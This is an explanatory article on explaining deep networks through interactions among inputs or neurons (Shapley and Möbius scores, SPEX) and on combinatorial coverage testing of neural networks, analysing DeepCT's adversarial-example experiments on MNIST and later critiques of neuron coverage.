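# Explaining deep networks by combinations of neurons and features

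## What an interaction is, and why single neurons or features may not be enough

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Programmers choose the layout of the layers, and a training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside them, often billions, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The network contains no rules that a person wrote, so it is hard to say why it produced a given output. Most explanations divide the network or its input into parts and estimate how much each part mattered. Some researchers doubt that separate estimates are enough, because parts may act jointly. They explain a network by groups of parts, such as several words that change an output together or a pattern of internal elements that are active at the same time.

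### A network small enough to work through by hand

The layers between input and output consist of neurons, which some papers call hidden units. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation, which goes to the next layer. A common choice of function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU neuron is therefore either off, with activation 0, or on to some degree.

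Here is a network with two inputs, two neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = −h₁ + 6h₂

Suppose the network rates film reviews, with positive outputs for praise. The input x₁ is 1 if the word "never" is present and 0 otherwise, and x₂ does the same for "fails". The first neuron adds up the negative words, counting "fails" twice. The second neuron is active only when both words are present, because x₁ + x₂ − 1 is above zero only when both inputs are 1.

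| Words present | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "never" | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| "fails" | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| both | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Knowing that h₁ is on is not enough to predict even the sign of the output, which may be −1, −2 or 3. Predicting the sign requires the states of both neurons. The output is 0 when both are off, negative when only h₁ is on, and positive when both are on. Studying neurons one at a time is harder still in larger networks, where a neuron may respond to several unrelated features of the input, and the network may represent more features than it has neurons by using overlapping sets of neurons (superposition).

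### The interaction in "never fails"

The phrase comes from *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), a method for finding interactions in the inputs of large language models. In its running example, a model rates the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as positive, but masking "never" reverses the rating. The table shows the same reversal with illustrative numbers.

The last column of the table is a masked output function. It gives the model's output f(S) when only the parts in a set S remain and some neutral stand-in replaces the rest. From its four values one can compute the interaction between the two words:

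f(both) − f("never") − f("fails") + f(neither) = 3 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 6

The formula compares the effect of adding "never" to a text with and without "fails". Adding "never" lowers the output by 1 if the text has neither word, but raises it by 5 if the text already has "fails". The interaction is the difference, 5 − (−1) = 6. Comparing the effect of adding "fails" with and without "never" also gives 6. If "never" had the same effect in both cases, the interaction would be zero, and the effects of the two words would add.

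*IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which applies the formula to systems that steer robots from images and instructions, treats a positive interaction as evidence that two parts complement each other and a negative one as evidence of redundancy or suppression. If "superb" and "brilliant" each raised a score by 3 but together raised it by only 4, their interaction would be 4 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −2. In a longer input, the result also depends on which other parts are present, so *IMPACT-VLA* averages the four-term difference over many combinations of other parts.

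For groups of any size there is a general version, the Möbius transform, which Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, describe as a principled way to isolate pure interactions. It takes the outputs for all subsets of a group and adds them with alternating signs:

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) f(T), summed over every subset T of S

In the example, this gives −1 for "never", −2 for "fails" and 6 for the pair, which add up to the full output of 3.

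### What one score per word leaves out

The most widely used explanations give each feature a single number. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys these methods and shows that the best known of them, SHAP and LIME, share one form: a constant plus one score for every feature that is present. SHAP takes its scores from the Shapley value, Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among the players. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that word is put back, taken over every possible order of putting the words back one at a time. "Never" changes the output by −1 if it comes first and by 5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 2. For "fails" the changes are −2 and 4, so its value is 1.

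A good argument for dividing the credit this way is Shapley's proof that only this rule meets four conditions at once: the scores add up to the whole change in output (here, 2 + 1 = 3), interchangeable players get equal scores, a player who never changes the output gets zero, and when games are added together, each player's scores add too.

But both words now have positive scores, although each alone makes the review worse. Each score is the word's own effect plus half of the interaction (−1 + 3 and −2 + 3), and the total doesn't show how much each part contributed. A network with outputs 0, 2, 1 and 3 for the same four inputs has no interaction, yet its Shapley values are also 2 and 1. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) states the general point that individual Shapley values cannot reveal synergies or redundancies among features.

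Using the scores to predict the network's output reveals the loss. Kang and colleagues measure faithfulness this way, by comparing an explanation's predictions with the model's real outputs on randomly masked inputs. Starting from 0, the Shapley scores predict an output of 2 for "never" alone, but the network gives −1. Even the best formula with a constant and one number per word accounts for only 5/14 of the variance in the four outputs, about 36%. Adding a term for the pair makes the fit exact.

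*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2024, answered correctly only 8% of the time on a version of the trolley problem (the dilemma of whether to divert a runaway trolley) modified so that one answer was clearly correct. SHAP, which scores words individually, attributed the failures to single occurrences of "trolley", but replacing the word with "tram" or "streetcar" changed little. An analysis of interactions identified a group of four words (two occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever"), and replacing all four with synonyms reduced the failure rate to near zero. This is one prompt and one rather old model, and some of the improvement may come simply from changing four words instead of one.

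Like single scores, interactions have the weakness of depending on how a part's absence is defined. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). If an absent feature takes the value 0, the two features each get half the credit. If the reference input is (1, 0) instead, the second feature gets all of it. The interaction also changes from 1 to 0, because removing x₁ now leaves its value at 1. With text, one can delete a word, cover it with a mask symbol or swap in another word, and these choices can produce different interactions.

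### Two meanings of "combination"

Papers in this field use "combination" for two different things, neither of which implies the other. One is a set of states that occur together on some input, such as h₁ on while h₂ is off. The other is an interaction, meaning an effect on the output that differs from the sum of the separate effects.

If two neurons, a and b, feed an output 2a + 3b, and four inputs set their activations to (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the outputs are 0, 2, 3 and 5. Since 5 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 0, the neurons do not interact. The same is true of any neurons that feed straight into a weighted sum, as those in the last hidden layer of a classifier usually do before the scores become probabilities. In the review network, the two words interact strongly but h₁ and h₂ do not, because the second neuron has already combined the words. Whether the parts of a network interact therefore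 depends on which parts one picks and where one measures the effect.

The reverse also happens. If a collection of reviews contained "never" only in the phrase "never fails", the data would have no example of "never" without "fails", but masking would still reveal the interaction of 6.

We can count joint states by running the network on a set of inputs and recording the activations, but to measure an interaction we have to intervene by removing parts of the network and running it again.

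### Combinatorial testing and covering arrays

Counting joint states comes from software testing. A program with 20 inputs of ten values each has 10²⁰ possible settings, far too many to try. NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a 2010 guide from the US standards institute, gives an example of code that fails only if the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300. Tests that start with neither condition true and make only one of them true will never trigger the failure. If a failure scores 1 and a correct run scores 0, the four cases score 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is an interaction of 1. Testing involves both meanings of "combination", because testers make states occur together to look for an effect that no single state has.

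*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined how many conditions it takes to cause a software failure. It analyzed 329 error reports from a large data-management system under development at NASA and compared them with earlier studies of other software, including medical devices recalled by their manufacturers. Testing all pairs of settings could have found 97% of the flaws in the 109 recalls with enough detail to judge. For the NASA system, NIST reports that 67% of failures involved a single parameter value, 93% involved at most two, and 98% involved at most three. No failure in any of the systems needed more than six conditions.

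Somebody noticed and documented these failures, but one that needs ten rare conditions might go unnoticed for years. NIST also warns that testing pairs alone may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more. Still, the general finding has held up. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared 295,624 sets of tests on eight open-source projects and found that the share of value combinations a set covers is a valid predictor of how well it detects faults.

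If few conditions matter at a time, a tester can do without most of the possible settings. A covering array is a list of tests in which every combination of values for every group of t parameters appears at least once. For three on-off parameters and t = 2, four tests are enough:

| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For any two columns, the rows contain 00, 01, 10 and 11. Exhaustive testing would need eight tests. Four of the eight triples never occur here, including 111, so a fault that occurs only when all three parameters are on would go undetected.

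The fraction of settings that must be tested shrinks quickly as parameters are added, since each test covers many groups at once. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fewest tests that cover all pairs of k on-off parameters as the smallest N for which k ≤ C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉), a binomial coefficient. Three parameters take 4 tests and ten take 6, whereas exhaustive testing of ten would take 1,024. *Combinatorial Methods for Testing and Analysis of Critical Software and Security Systems*, a 2019 tutorial by Kuhn, Simos and Kacker, reports that for 34 on-off parameters, which have 17 billion settings, 33 tests cover every triple and 85 cover every group of four.

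*Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applies the idea to neural networks with DeepCT, which treats neurons as the parameters and counts their joint on-off states. The analogy is imperfect in at least two ways. First, a tester can set a switch directly, but a neuron's state depends on the input, and some joint states may be unreachable. In the review network, for example, no combination of the two words turns h₂ on while h₁ is off. Second, the reason software faults involve so few conditions may not apply to neural networks. That reason may lie in branching statements, since the 2019 tutorial reports that the number of conditions in those statements in avionics code follows a distribution similar to that of faults in untested software. A neural network has no such statements, and one neuron may take in thousands of numbers at once, so researchers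 have to find out by experiment whether its errors also involve only a handful of neurons.

### How fast combinations multiply

The parts in an interaction can be things other than neurons. In work on inputs, they may be words, sentences, documents or image patches. Other researchers use concepts that people have labelled, such as "water" or "blue", and describe a neuron by a logical combination of them. Butler and colleagues also look for interactions among training examples and among attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from one position in a text to another. On a set of US history questions, they found that heads in the early layers contributed largely independently, while interactions became more pronounced in later layers. One score per part may therefore be enough in some places in a network.

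The number of groups quickly becomes unmanageable, whatever the parts are. One of the networks on which Ma and colleagues tried DeepCT was tiny, with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 64 neurons. The table shows the number of possible groups in one layer of 64 neurons, next to the number of word groups in a text of 1,000 words.

| Parts per group | Groups of neurons | On-off states of those groups | Groups of words |
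|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,016 | 8,064 | 499,500 |
| 3 | 41,664 | 333,312 | about 166 million |
| 4 | 635,376 | about 10 million | about 41 billion |

The 64 neurons have 2⁶⁴ possible on-off patterns, roughly 18 billion billion. The number of combinations also limits exact Shapley values, which require the output for every subset of the features. Sarpong and Commey consider computing them generally infeasible beyond about 20 features.

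Covering arrays help less with explanation than with testing. A single input to the 64-neuron layer covers one on-off state for each of the 2,016 pairs, and a tester only needs every state to appear in at least one input. Explaining an output also requires finding which pairs affected it. Kang and colleagues make this search manageable by assuming that only a few interactions, each among a few parts, drive the output.

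## DeepCT: counting combinations of active and inactive neurons

Ma and colleagues first described DeepCT in their 2018 preprint. *DeepCT* (2019), by Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, is a shorter version presented at SANER, a software engineering conference. They wanted to find adversarial examples, which are slightly changed inputs that a network classifies differently from the originals. They were not trying to explain how networks reach their decisions, but researchers who study that use the same on-off patterns of neurons.

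### Why layers, and why combinations

The name plays on computed tomography, the medical scan that images the body slice by slice. DeepCT examines a network one layer at a time. Ma and colleagues conclude that a tester should explore each layer separately because layers have different functions. In an image classifier, for example, neurons in early layers tend to respond to edges and corners, those in later layers to textures, and those in the last layers to parts of objects.

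Ma and colleagues base their argument for combinations on how neurons are connected. Neurons in the same layer of a standard network don't send signals to each other, but each neuron in the next layer adds up their activations, so its state depends on all of them together. They call this an "intangible" interaction. However, DeepCT measures combinations of active and inactive neurons, not their combined effect on the output.

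Earlier testing methods counted neurons one at a time. Neuron coverage, a measure from 2017, is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. Sun, Huang and Kroening (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, showed that high neuron coverage is easy to reach. For each of ten networks that classify handwritten digits, they picked 25 images at random and gave the blank pixels faint random values. These 25 inputs reached almost 100% neuron coverage, though none of them was an adversarial example. Once coverage is that high, more tests can hardly raise it, even if many errors remain.

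### Sparse coverage, dense coverage and completeness

DeepCT counts a neuron as active (1) if its output is above zero and as inactive (0) otherwise. An activation configuration assigns one of these states to every neuron in a chosen set from the same layer, so a group of t neurons has 2ᵗ configurations. A set of test inputs covers a configuration if at least one of the inputs produces it. Ma and colleagues define three measures:

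- Sparse coverage is the share of t-neuron groups for which the inputs cover all 2ᵗ configurations.
- Dense coverage is the share of configurations that the inputs cover, counted over all groups.
- (p,t)-completeness is the share of groups for which the inputs cover at least a fraction p of the configurations.

All three have forerunners in ordinary software testing. NIST's *Variable value configuration coverage* defines the fraction of configurations covered for one group of variables, and dense coverage is the average of that fraction over all groups. *CCM guide 130107*, a 2013 guide to a NIST measuring tool, gives an example with four variables. The tests cover half of the configurations for one pair of variables, three-quarters for three pairs and all of them for two pairs. Overall coverage is therefore 79%, and the (0.5,2)-completeness is 100%.

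Ma and colleagues illustrate their versions with four neurons and four test inputs:

| Input | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | n₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Four neurons form six pairs. For four of these pairs, such as n₁ and n₂, the rows contain 00, 01, 10 and 11. But n₁ always has the same state as n₃, and n₂ the same state as n₄, so these two pairs show only 00 and 11. The sparse coverage is therefore 4/6, or 66.6%. The dense coverage is (4 × 4 + 2 × 2)/24 = 20/24, or 83.3%. The (0.5,2)-completeness is 100%, because every pair shows at least half of its configurations, and the (1,2)-completeness is the same as the sparse coverage. Coverage falls quickly as the groups get larger. Each of the four triples shows only four of its eight configurations, so for t = 3 the same inputs have a dense coverage of 50% and a sparse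 coverage of zero.

Coverage may be low because the tester has tried too few inputs, or because no input can produce the missing configurations, such as h₂ on with h₁ off in the film review network. All four possible inputs to that network together give a dense coverage of 75% and a sparse coverage of zero. For a larger network, a tester usually doesn't know the highest possible coverage.

### How the algorithm generates tests

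DeepCT starts from seed images that the network classifies correctly. For each seed, it goes through the hidden layers from first to last and repeats these steps:

1. List the configurations in the layer that no test generated so far for this seed has produced.
2. Pick one of them at random as the target.
3. Use a solver to look for a changed copy of the seed that produces the target.
4. Run the copy through the network and cross off every configuration it covers, which may be more than the target.
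5. Store the copy as an adversarial example if the network puts it in a different class from the seed, and otherwise as a passed test.

The algorithm moves to the next layer when the list is empty or the time runs out. If the solver finds nothing for a target, the algorithm in the preprint drops that target after one attempt, while the one in the 2019 version of the paper leaves it on the list until the time limit.

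Step 3 contains the mathematics. It is hard to work backwards from a pattern of activations to an input, because every ReLU neuron may be on or off and each pattern makes the network a different function. Once the pattern is fixed, however, the function is linear. Ma and colleagues therefore adopt the generator of Sun and colleagues, which holds the neurons in earlier layers in the states they have for the seed. What reaches a neuron in the layer under test is then a weighted sum of pixel values plus a constant. "On" means that this sum is above zero, and "off" means that it is not. Finding the new image x′ from the seed x becomes a linear program, a standard type of problem for which fast solvers exist:

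minimise ε, subject to

−ε ≤ x′ᵢ − xᵢ ≤ ε for every pixel i,

every neuron in earlier layers keeps its state, and

the target neurons take their target states.

The number ε is the largest change to any single pixel and serves here as the measure of visibility. The solver looks for the smallest ε at which some change to the image produces the target.

The review network can serve as an example if its two inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, as pixels do. With both inputs at 0, both neurons are off. Turning both on requires x₁ + 2x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ > 1, and the smallest change that meets these conditions raises both inputs to just over 0.5. Turning on h₂ alone still requires x₁ + x₂ > 1, but keeping h₁ off requires x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 0, which is possible only if both inputs are 0. The linear program therefore has no solution for this target.

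In the first hidden layer, if there is no solution, no image can produce the target. In a deeper layer, the lack of a solution may only mean that no image can produce the target while all earlier neurons keep the states they have for the seed. Sun and colleagues accept this compromise because trying even some of the other combinations of earlier states would take too much computation. Their program tries up to 40 seed images per target to make up for failures.

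### The experiment on handwritten digits

Ma and colleagues tested two small networks trained on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The first network has hidden layers of 64, 32 and 64 neurons, and the second has hidden layers of 84, 42, 64, 42 and 84. Both classify about 97.5% of test images correctly. The researchers chose 1,000 test images that the networks classified correctly as seeds.

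They began with random testing, making 10,000 copies of each seed and changing every pixel by a random amount of up to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. This produced adversarial examples for 194 seeds on the first network and 178 on the second. In all, 266 different seeds failed, 106 of them on both networks. They removed these 266, reasoning that such fragile images yield many adversarial examples and would inflate the results. They then sampled 50 of the remaining 734 seeds for DeepCT, with t = 2.

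The table gives averages per seed. The coverage values are for the pairs within all hidden layers, and each DeepCT row includes the tests from the rows above it.

| Tests | Sparse (%) | Dense (%) | (0.5,2) (%) | (0.75,2) (%) | Number of tests | Adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First network** | | | | | | |
| Random | 2.28 | 34.95 | 33.75 | 3.75 | 10,000 | 0.00 |
| DeepCT, layer 1 | 60.27 | 81.56 | 95.01 | 70.98 | 4,073 | 0.29 |
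| + layer 2 | 76.94 | 91.98 | 99.67 | 91.30 | 6,768 | 2.17 |
| + layer 3 | 93.62 | 98.23 | 100.00 | 99.32 | 8,032 | 9.91 |
| **Second network** | | | | | | |
| Random | 1.18 | 32.56 | 26.98 | 2.10 | 10,000 | 0.00 |
| DeepCT, layer 1 | 46.96 | 75.10 | 91.95 | 61.50 | 8,547 | 1.87 |
| + layer 2 | 68.91 | 87.52 | 98.64 | 82.55 | 11,573 | 3.53 |
| + layer 3 | 97.15 | 99.05 | 100.00 | 99.03 | 13,129 | 8.84 |
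| + layer 4 | 97.41 | 99.11 | 100.00 | 99.03 | 13,217 | 9.35 |
| + layer 5 | 97.81 | 99.21 | 100.00 | 99.03 | 13,351 | 9.98 |

For the second network after layer 2, the preprint's text in one place gives the (0.75,2) value as 99.03%, while the table gives 82.55%. The table must be right, because a pair with at least three covered configurations also has at least two, so the (0.75,2) value cannot exceed the (0.5,2) value of 98.64%.

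The tests for the first layer were enough for DeepCT to find adversarial examples within the limit of 0.15 for all 50 seeds on both networks. Random testing found none, but this is not evidence against it, because Ma and colleagues chose the 50 seeds from those on which it had failed. On the full 1,000 seeds, random testing found adversarial examples for 19% on the first network and 18% on the second.

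The coverage of the random tests is more informative. Any single image has a dense coverage of 25%, because it produces one of the four possible configurations for each pair. On the first network, 10,000 noisy copies raised this only to about 35%. The (0.5,2)-completeness was 33.75%, which means that in two-thirds of the pairs neither neuron ever changed its state. This is roughly what one would expect if only one neuron in five ever switched (0.81² ≈ 0.66). Counting the single neurons that switched would therefore have been enough to show that the random tests fell short.

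### Does the gain come from the pairs or from the solver?

Noise probably switched so few neurons because random changes to the pixels mostly cancel out. For example, if a neuron in the first hidden layer receives 784 pixels, each with a weight of +1 or −1, uniform noise of up to 0.15 per pixel in either direction typically shifts the neuron's sum by about 2.4. If every pixel instead changes by 0.15 in the direction that matches the sign of its weight, the sum shifts by 784 × 0.15, or about 118. A linear program finds coordinated changes of this kind.

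Something similar holds for the network's final decision. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that if the boundary between two classes is nearly flat, random noise has to be about √d times as large as the smallest class-changing perturbation to flip the class, where d is the number of inputs. For 784 pixels the factor is 28. This factor applies to the overall length of the change, not the largest change to one pixel, so it does not carry over exactly, but random noise is still a weak way to find adversarial examples. For each of their ten networks, Sun and colleagues tried 100,000 random variations within 0.1 of one image, and they found adversarial examples for only one network.

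The solver may therefore account for much of DeepCT's success, regardless of its targets. One could check whether pairs matter by giving the same solver single neurons as targets, with the same seeds and number of tests, but Ma and colleagues did not run this comparison.

The closest substitute is *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which used linear programming to turn on neurons one at a time. On an MNIST network, the tests reached 97.60% neuron coverage, and 13.93% of them were adversarial. This shows that a solver can find many adversarial examples without counting combinations. It does not show that single neurons make better targets than pairs, because the network was different and the limit on pixel changes was 0.3 instead of 0.15. The same experiments included a criterion involving several neurons, in which a change in one neuron's state had to switch a neuron in the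 next layer while all others in the first neuron's layer kept their states. On MNIST, 0.02% of those tests were adversarial. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the share was 0.36%, against 0.79% for single neurons. But these runs started from 1,000 images instead of one and covered only some of the neurons, so this comparison is loose too.

The set-up may also explain part of the gap in coverage. The random copies stayed within 0.15 of the seed. The solver aimed for the smallest possible change, but Ma and colleagues don't describe an upper limit. If some of the solver's tests went further than 0.15, they could have reached configurations that the random tests could not.

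The experiment also tested only one group size, t = 2. Ma and colleagues suggest that small combinations may expose many faults in neural networks, as they do in ordinary software, but to support this they would have needed to run DeepCT with at least t = 1 and t = 3 as well.

There is still a reasonable argument for measuring coverage. If 10,000 random tests find nothing, the tester doesn't know what they missed, but a coverage table at least lists the untried configurations. How useful this is depends on whether untried configurations contain more faults, which later experiments examined.

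### What the differences between layers may mean

The share of adversarial tests rises steeply from layer to layer. In the first network, multiplying this share by the number of tests gives roughly 12 adversarial examples per seed after the first layer, 147 after the second and 796 after the third. About half of the 1,264 tests added for the third layer were therefore adversarial. In the second network, about half of the tests added for the third layer were also adversarial, as were about three-quarters of the 222 tests added for the fourth and fifth layers.

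Ma and colleagues take the jumps as a sign that layers contribute differently to finding adversarial examples and that some may need more intensive testing. But DeepCT always works through the layers in the same order, so the effect of a layer's depth can't be separated from the effect of testing it later. By the time DeepCT reaches the third layer, it has already covered the easy configurations there by accident. Covering the rest may require more unusual images, which a network is more likely to misclassify anyway.

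The table allows an estimate of the accidental coverage. The first hidden layer of the first network contains 2,016 of its 4,528 within-layer pairs, or 44.5%. Yet the tests for this layer alone brought sparse coverage to 60.27%, so at least 700 pairs in the later layers were complete before DeepCT generated any tests for those layers. In the second network, the fourth and fifth layers contain 4,347 of 10,710 pairs. After the third layer, only about 305 pairs in the whole network still lacked a configuration, so at least 93% of the pairs in the last two layers were already complete. This explains why those layers needed only 222 new tests, so the low number is no reason to think that they matter less.

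Those 222 tests also show that coverage and faults are only loosely connected. They raised sparse coverage by 0.66 percentage points but added about 170 adversarial examples per seed. The 8,547 tests for the first layer had raised sparse coverage from almost nothing to 47% and produced about 160 adversarial examples per seed.

Testing each layer on its own, or in reverse order, would separate the effect of depth from that of testing order. Sun and colleagues used different criteria, and their results don't separate the two. On MNIST, they found most adversarial examples when they tested the middle layers. On CIFAR-10, they found smaller changes that fooled the network when they tested deeper layers.

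### How the cost grows

A layer of n neurons has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each with four configurations. The table compares the two MNIST networks to a single layer of 4,096 neurons, a width found in image classifiers from the mid-2010s.

| | Pairs | Configurations of pairs | Configurations of triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 4,528 | 18,112 | 706,304 |
| Second network | 10,710 | 42,840 | about 2 million |
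| One layer of 4,096 neurons | about 8.4 million | about 33.5 million | about 92 billion |

Storing the records takes little memory, at least for pairs. At one bit per configuration, the 33.5 million entries for the wide layer take up about four megabytes. The difficulty is the time needed to generate the tests. On MNIST networks, Sun and colleagues measured between 0.5 and 0.9 seconds for each use of the solver, so the 8,032 tests per seed on the first network would take over an hour. If the number of tests grew in proportion to the number of configurations, the wide layer would need about 15 million tests per seed. At half a second each, these would take 86 days, and the linear programs would also be larger.

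The small size of covering arrays suggests that proportional growth may be too pessimistic. If a tester could set 64 neurons independently, only ten tests would cover all their pairs. DeepCT generated 4,073 tests on average for a layer of that size. Some configurations may be impossible, but the search for the smallest change probably also increases the number of tests. A test that barely differs from the seed leaves most neurons in the same states, so it covers few new configurations besides its target.

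Ma and colleagues doubted that the solver would scale to networks in practical use. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), a review, judged that DeepCT's effectiveness on large and complex networks "remains to be seen", and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) notes that it may need a great deal of computation for large models. Testing only a sample of combinations would reduce the computation. Sun and colleagues did this when they applied their own criteria to VGG16, a large image classifier, testing 2,000 randomly chosen pairs of neuron groups instead of all of them. The solver could also be replaced, since DeepCT's algorithm works with any method of generating tests. DeepCT would then no longer depend on ReLU neurons, which the linear program requires.

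### Why coverage alone is not an explanation

An explanation of a decision has to connect what happens inside the network with the output. The formulas for sparse coverage, dense coverage and completeness contain only the states of neurons and a set of test inputs. Suppose the output of the review network were h₁ + 6h₂ instead of −h₁ + 6h₂. The word "never" on its own would then score 1 instead of −1, which would change it from criticism to praise. The hidden neurons would behave as before, so these measures could not distinguish the two networks on any set of inputs.

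DeepCT checks the network's output to see whether a test is adversarial, but this does not identify the combination responsible. Each test puts all 4,528 pairs of the first network into some configuration, and DeepCT targets only one of them. The error may depend on that pair, another pair, a single neuron or a much larger group. To show that the pair matters, one could switch its two neurons back to their original states, leaving the rest of the layer unchanged, and see whether the network returns to the right answer. One could also check whether the same configuration occurs with the same wrong answer on many other images.

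DeepCT's tests could be used for the second kind of check, since each has a full set of on-off states and a predicted class. Ma and colleagues report only totals and do not relate any particular pair of neurons to a property of the digits. Even if one on-off combination of two neurons reliably accompanied a mistake, such as classifying a 4 as a 9, that would not show which pen strokes produced the combination.

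## Does covering more neuron combinations reveal more faults?

DeepCT assumes that tests with new combinations of neuron states are more likely to expose errors than tests that repeat old ones. Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly checked a simpler version of this assumption, about single neurons, and have mostly found evidence against it. They have studied combinations of neurons much less. Some researchers now test combinations of input properties instead.

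### Adding the next layer

DeepCT measures each layer separately, so it doesn't record what happens in the next layer when two neurons are on together. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon and Fleming, 2019) therefore uses groups of three neurons, two from one layer and one from the next. Each group contains three pairs, and a pair counts as covered once the tests have produced all four of its on-off configurations. The pair within a layer comes from combinatorial testing. The two pairs that cross layers imitate a rule for testing conventional software, which requires tests to show that each condition can change a decision on its own.

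The imitation is incomplete because the measure, like DeepCT's, still counts only states and doesn't show which neuron switched another. A strong effect of one neuron on another can even make full coverage impossible. In the film review network, if a positive output counts as "on", no choice of words can turn h₂ on while the output is off, so this pair can never be fully covered.

Sekhon and Fleming tried the measure on three versions of LeNet, a family of small digit classifiers. Ten random images covered an average of 8.9% on the new measure and 30.5% on ordinary neuron coverage. They then generated tests by gradient ascent, which changes an image in small steps to raise the activations of neurons that should be on and lower those that should be off. After 550 such tests, neuron coverage was 98.5%, but coverage on the new measure was only 31%. The gap doesn't prove that much remained to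 be tested. On one of the networks, most images turned on every neuron, so two images were enough for full neuron coverage. Some of the configurations that the new measure requires may also be impossible to produce.

Sekhon and Fleming counted 483 of the 550 tests (87.8%) as exposing errors, compared with less than 10% for DeepCT on a network of similar size. But they counted an error whenever several networks disagreed about an image, and their search aimed for disagreement as well as coverage. The search also started from all images, including any on which the networks already disagreed. The high error rate is therefore not evidence that groups of three are better targets than pairs.

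### Features instead of neurons

Another way to limit the number of combinations is to summarise each layer first. In *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation*, Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues (2021) run the training images through a network and apply a standard statistical technique, such as principal component analysis, to the values in each layer. This reduces up to thousands of neurons to a few hidden features (properties that the network represents internally), each a weighted sum of neuron values. They then divide each feature's range into intervals and build a Bayesian network, a graph whose tables give the probability that a feature falls in a certain interval for each combination of intervals in the previous layer.

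Berthier and colleagues define two main measures. Feature coverage is the average share of each feature's intervals that the tests reach often enough. Feature-dependence coverage applies the same idea to the entries in the probability tables, so it also takes in combinations. In their example, three layers have two features each, and every feature has two intervals. A feature in the second or third layer has a table with 2 × 4 = 8 entries. The tests reach every interval, so feature coverage is 100%, but two of the four tables contain a zero. Feature-dependence coverage is therefore

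(8/8 + 8/8 + 7/8 + 7/8) / 4 = 15/16, or about 94%.

The two gaps are combinations of features, so counting features one at a time misses them. The tables stay manageable only with few features, because five features with five intervals each already have 3,125 combinations.

Berthier and colleagues generated tests for two small digit classifiers using a linear program, as DeepCT does. For each measure, they plotted 360 runs of up to 100 attempts. When the goal was feature coverage, 10% to 60% of attempts produced a new test, and coverage often stayed flat while the number of tests grew. Most adversarial examples appeared within the first 30 to 40 attempts, and most came from runs whose targets included ranges that no training image had reached. This suggests that extreme values of single features helped find errors. It is unclear whether combinations helped, because there is no comparison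 of fault counts with and without them.

The Bayesian network is also meant to explain outputs, since one can calculate which feature intervals probably accompanied a given output class. But the experiments evaluated only test generation. The arrows in the graph only reflect the order of the layers, and nobody intervened on a feature to see whether the output changed.

### Experiments on single-neuron coverage

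Li and colleagues (2019) raised an early objection in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. Coverage measures divide the space of possible activations into small regions. In a preliminary study, Li and colleagues found adversarial examples throughout this space, while natural inputs were very sparse. They concluded that earlier methods had probably found faults by searching for adversarial examples rather than by achieving high coverage.

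Their argument should apply even more strongly to combinations, which divide the space more finely. MNIST's 60,000 training images can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible on-off patterns in a layer of 64 neurons. The conclusion is also consistent with the doubt about whether DeepCT succeeded because it covered pairs or because of its solver.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested single-neuron coverage on a larger scale. They modified two standard algorithms for finding adversarial examples to reward more even activation across the neurons in a layer. They varied the strength of this reward and other settings to generate 2,095 test sets with over 200,000 images, for eight networks that classify digits, classify small photographs or steer a car. They calculated how neuron coverage correlated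 with the number of errors found, the realism of the images and the balance of the network's predictions across classes.

| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation with coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| Realism | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Balance of predictions | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

These figures are strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a goal when generating tests, the use Harel-Canada and colleagues warn about. They are weaker evidence that coverage is unrelated to the quality of a test set, because an algorithm that has to activate more neurons as well as cause errors will usually cause fewer errors than one that only has to cause errors.

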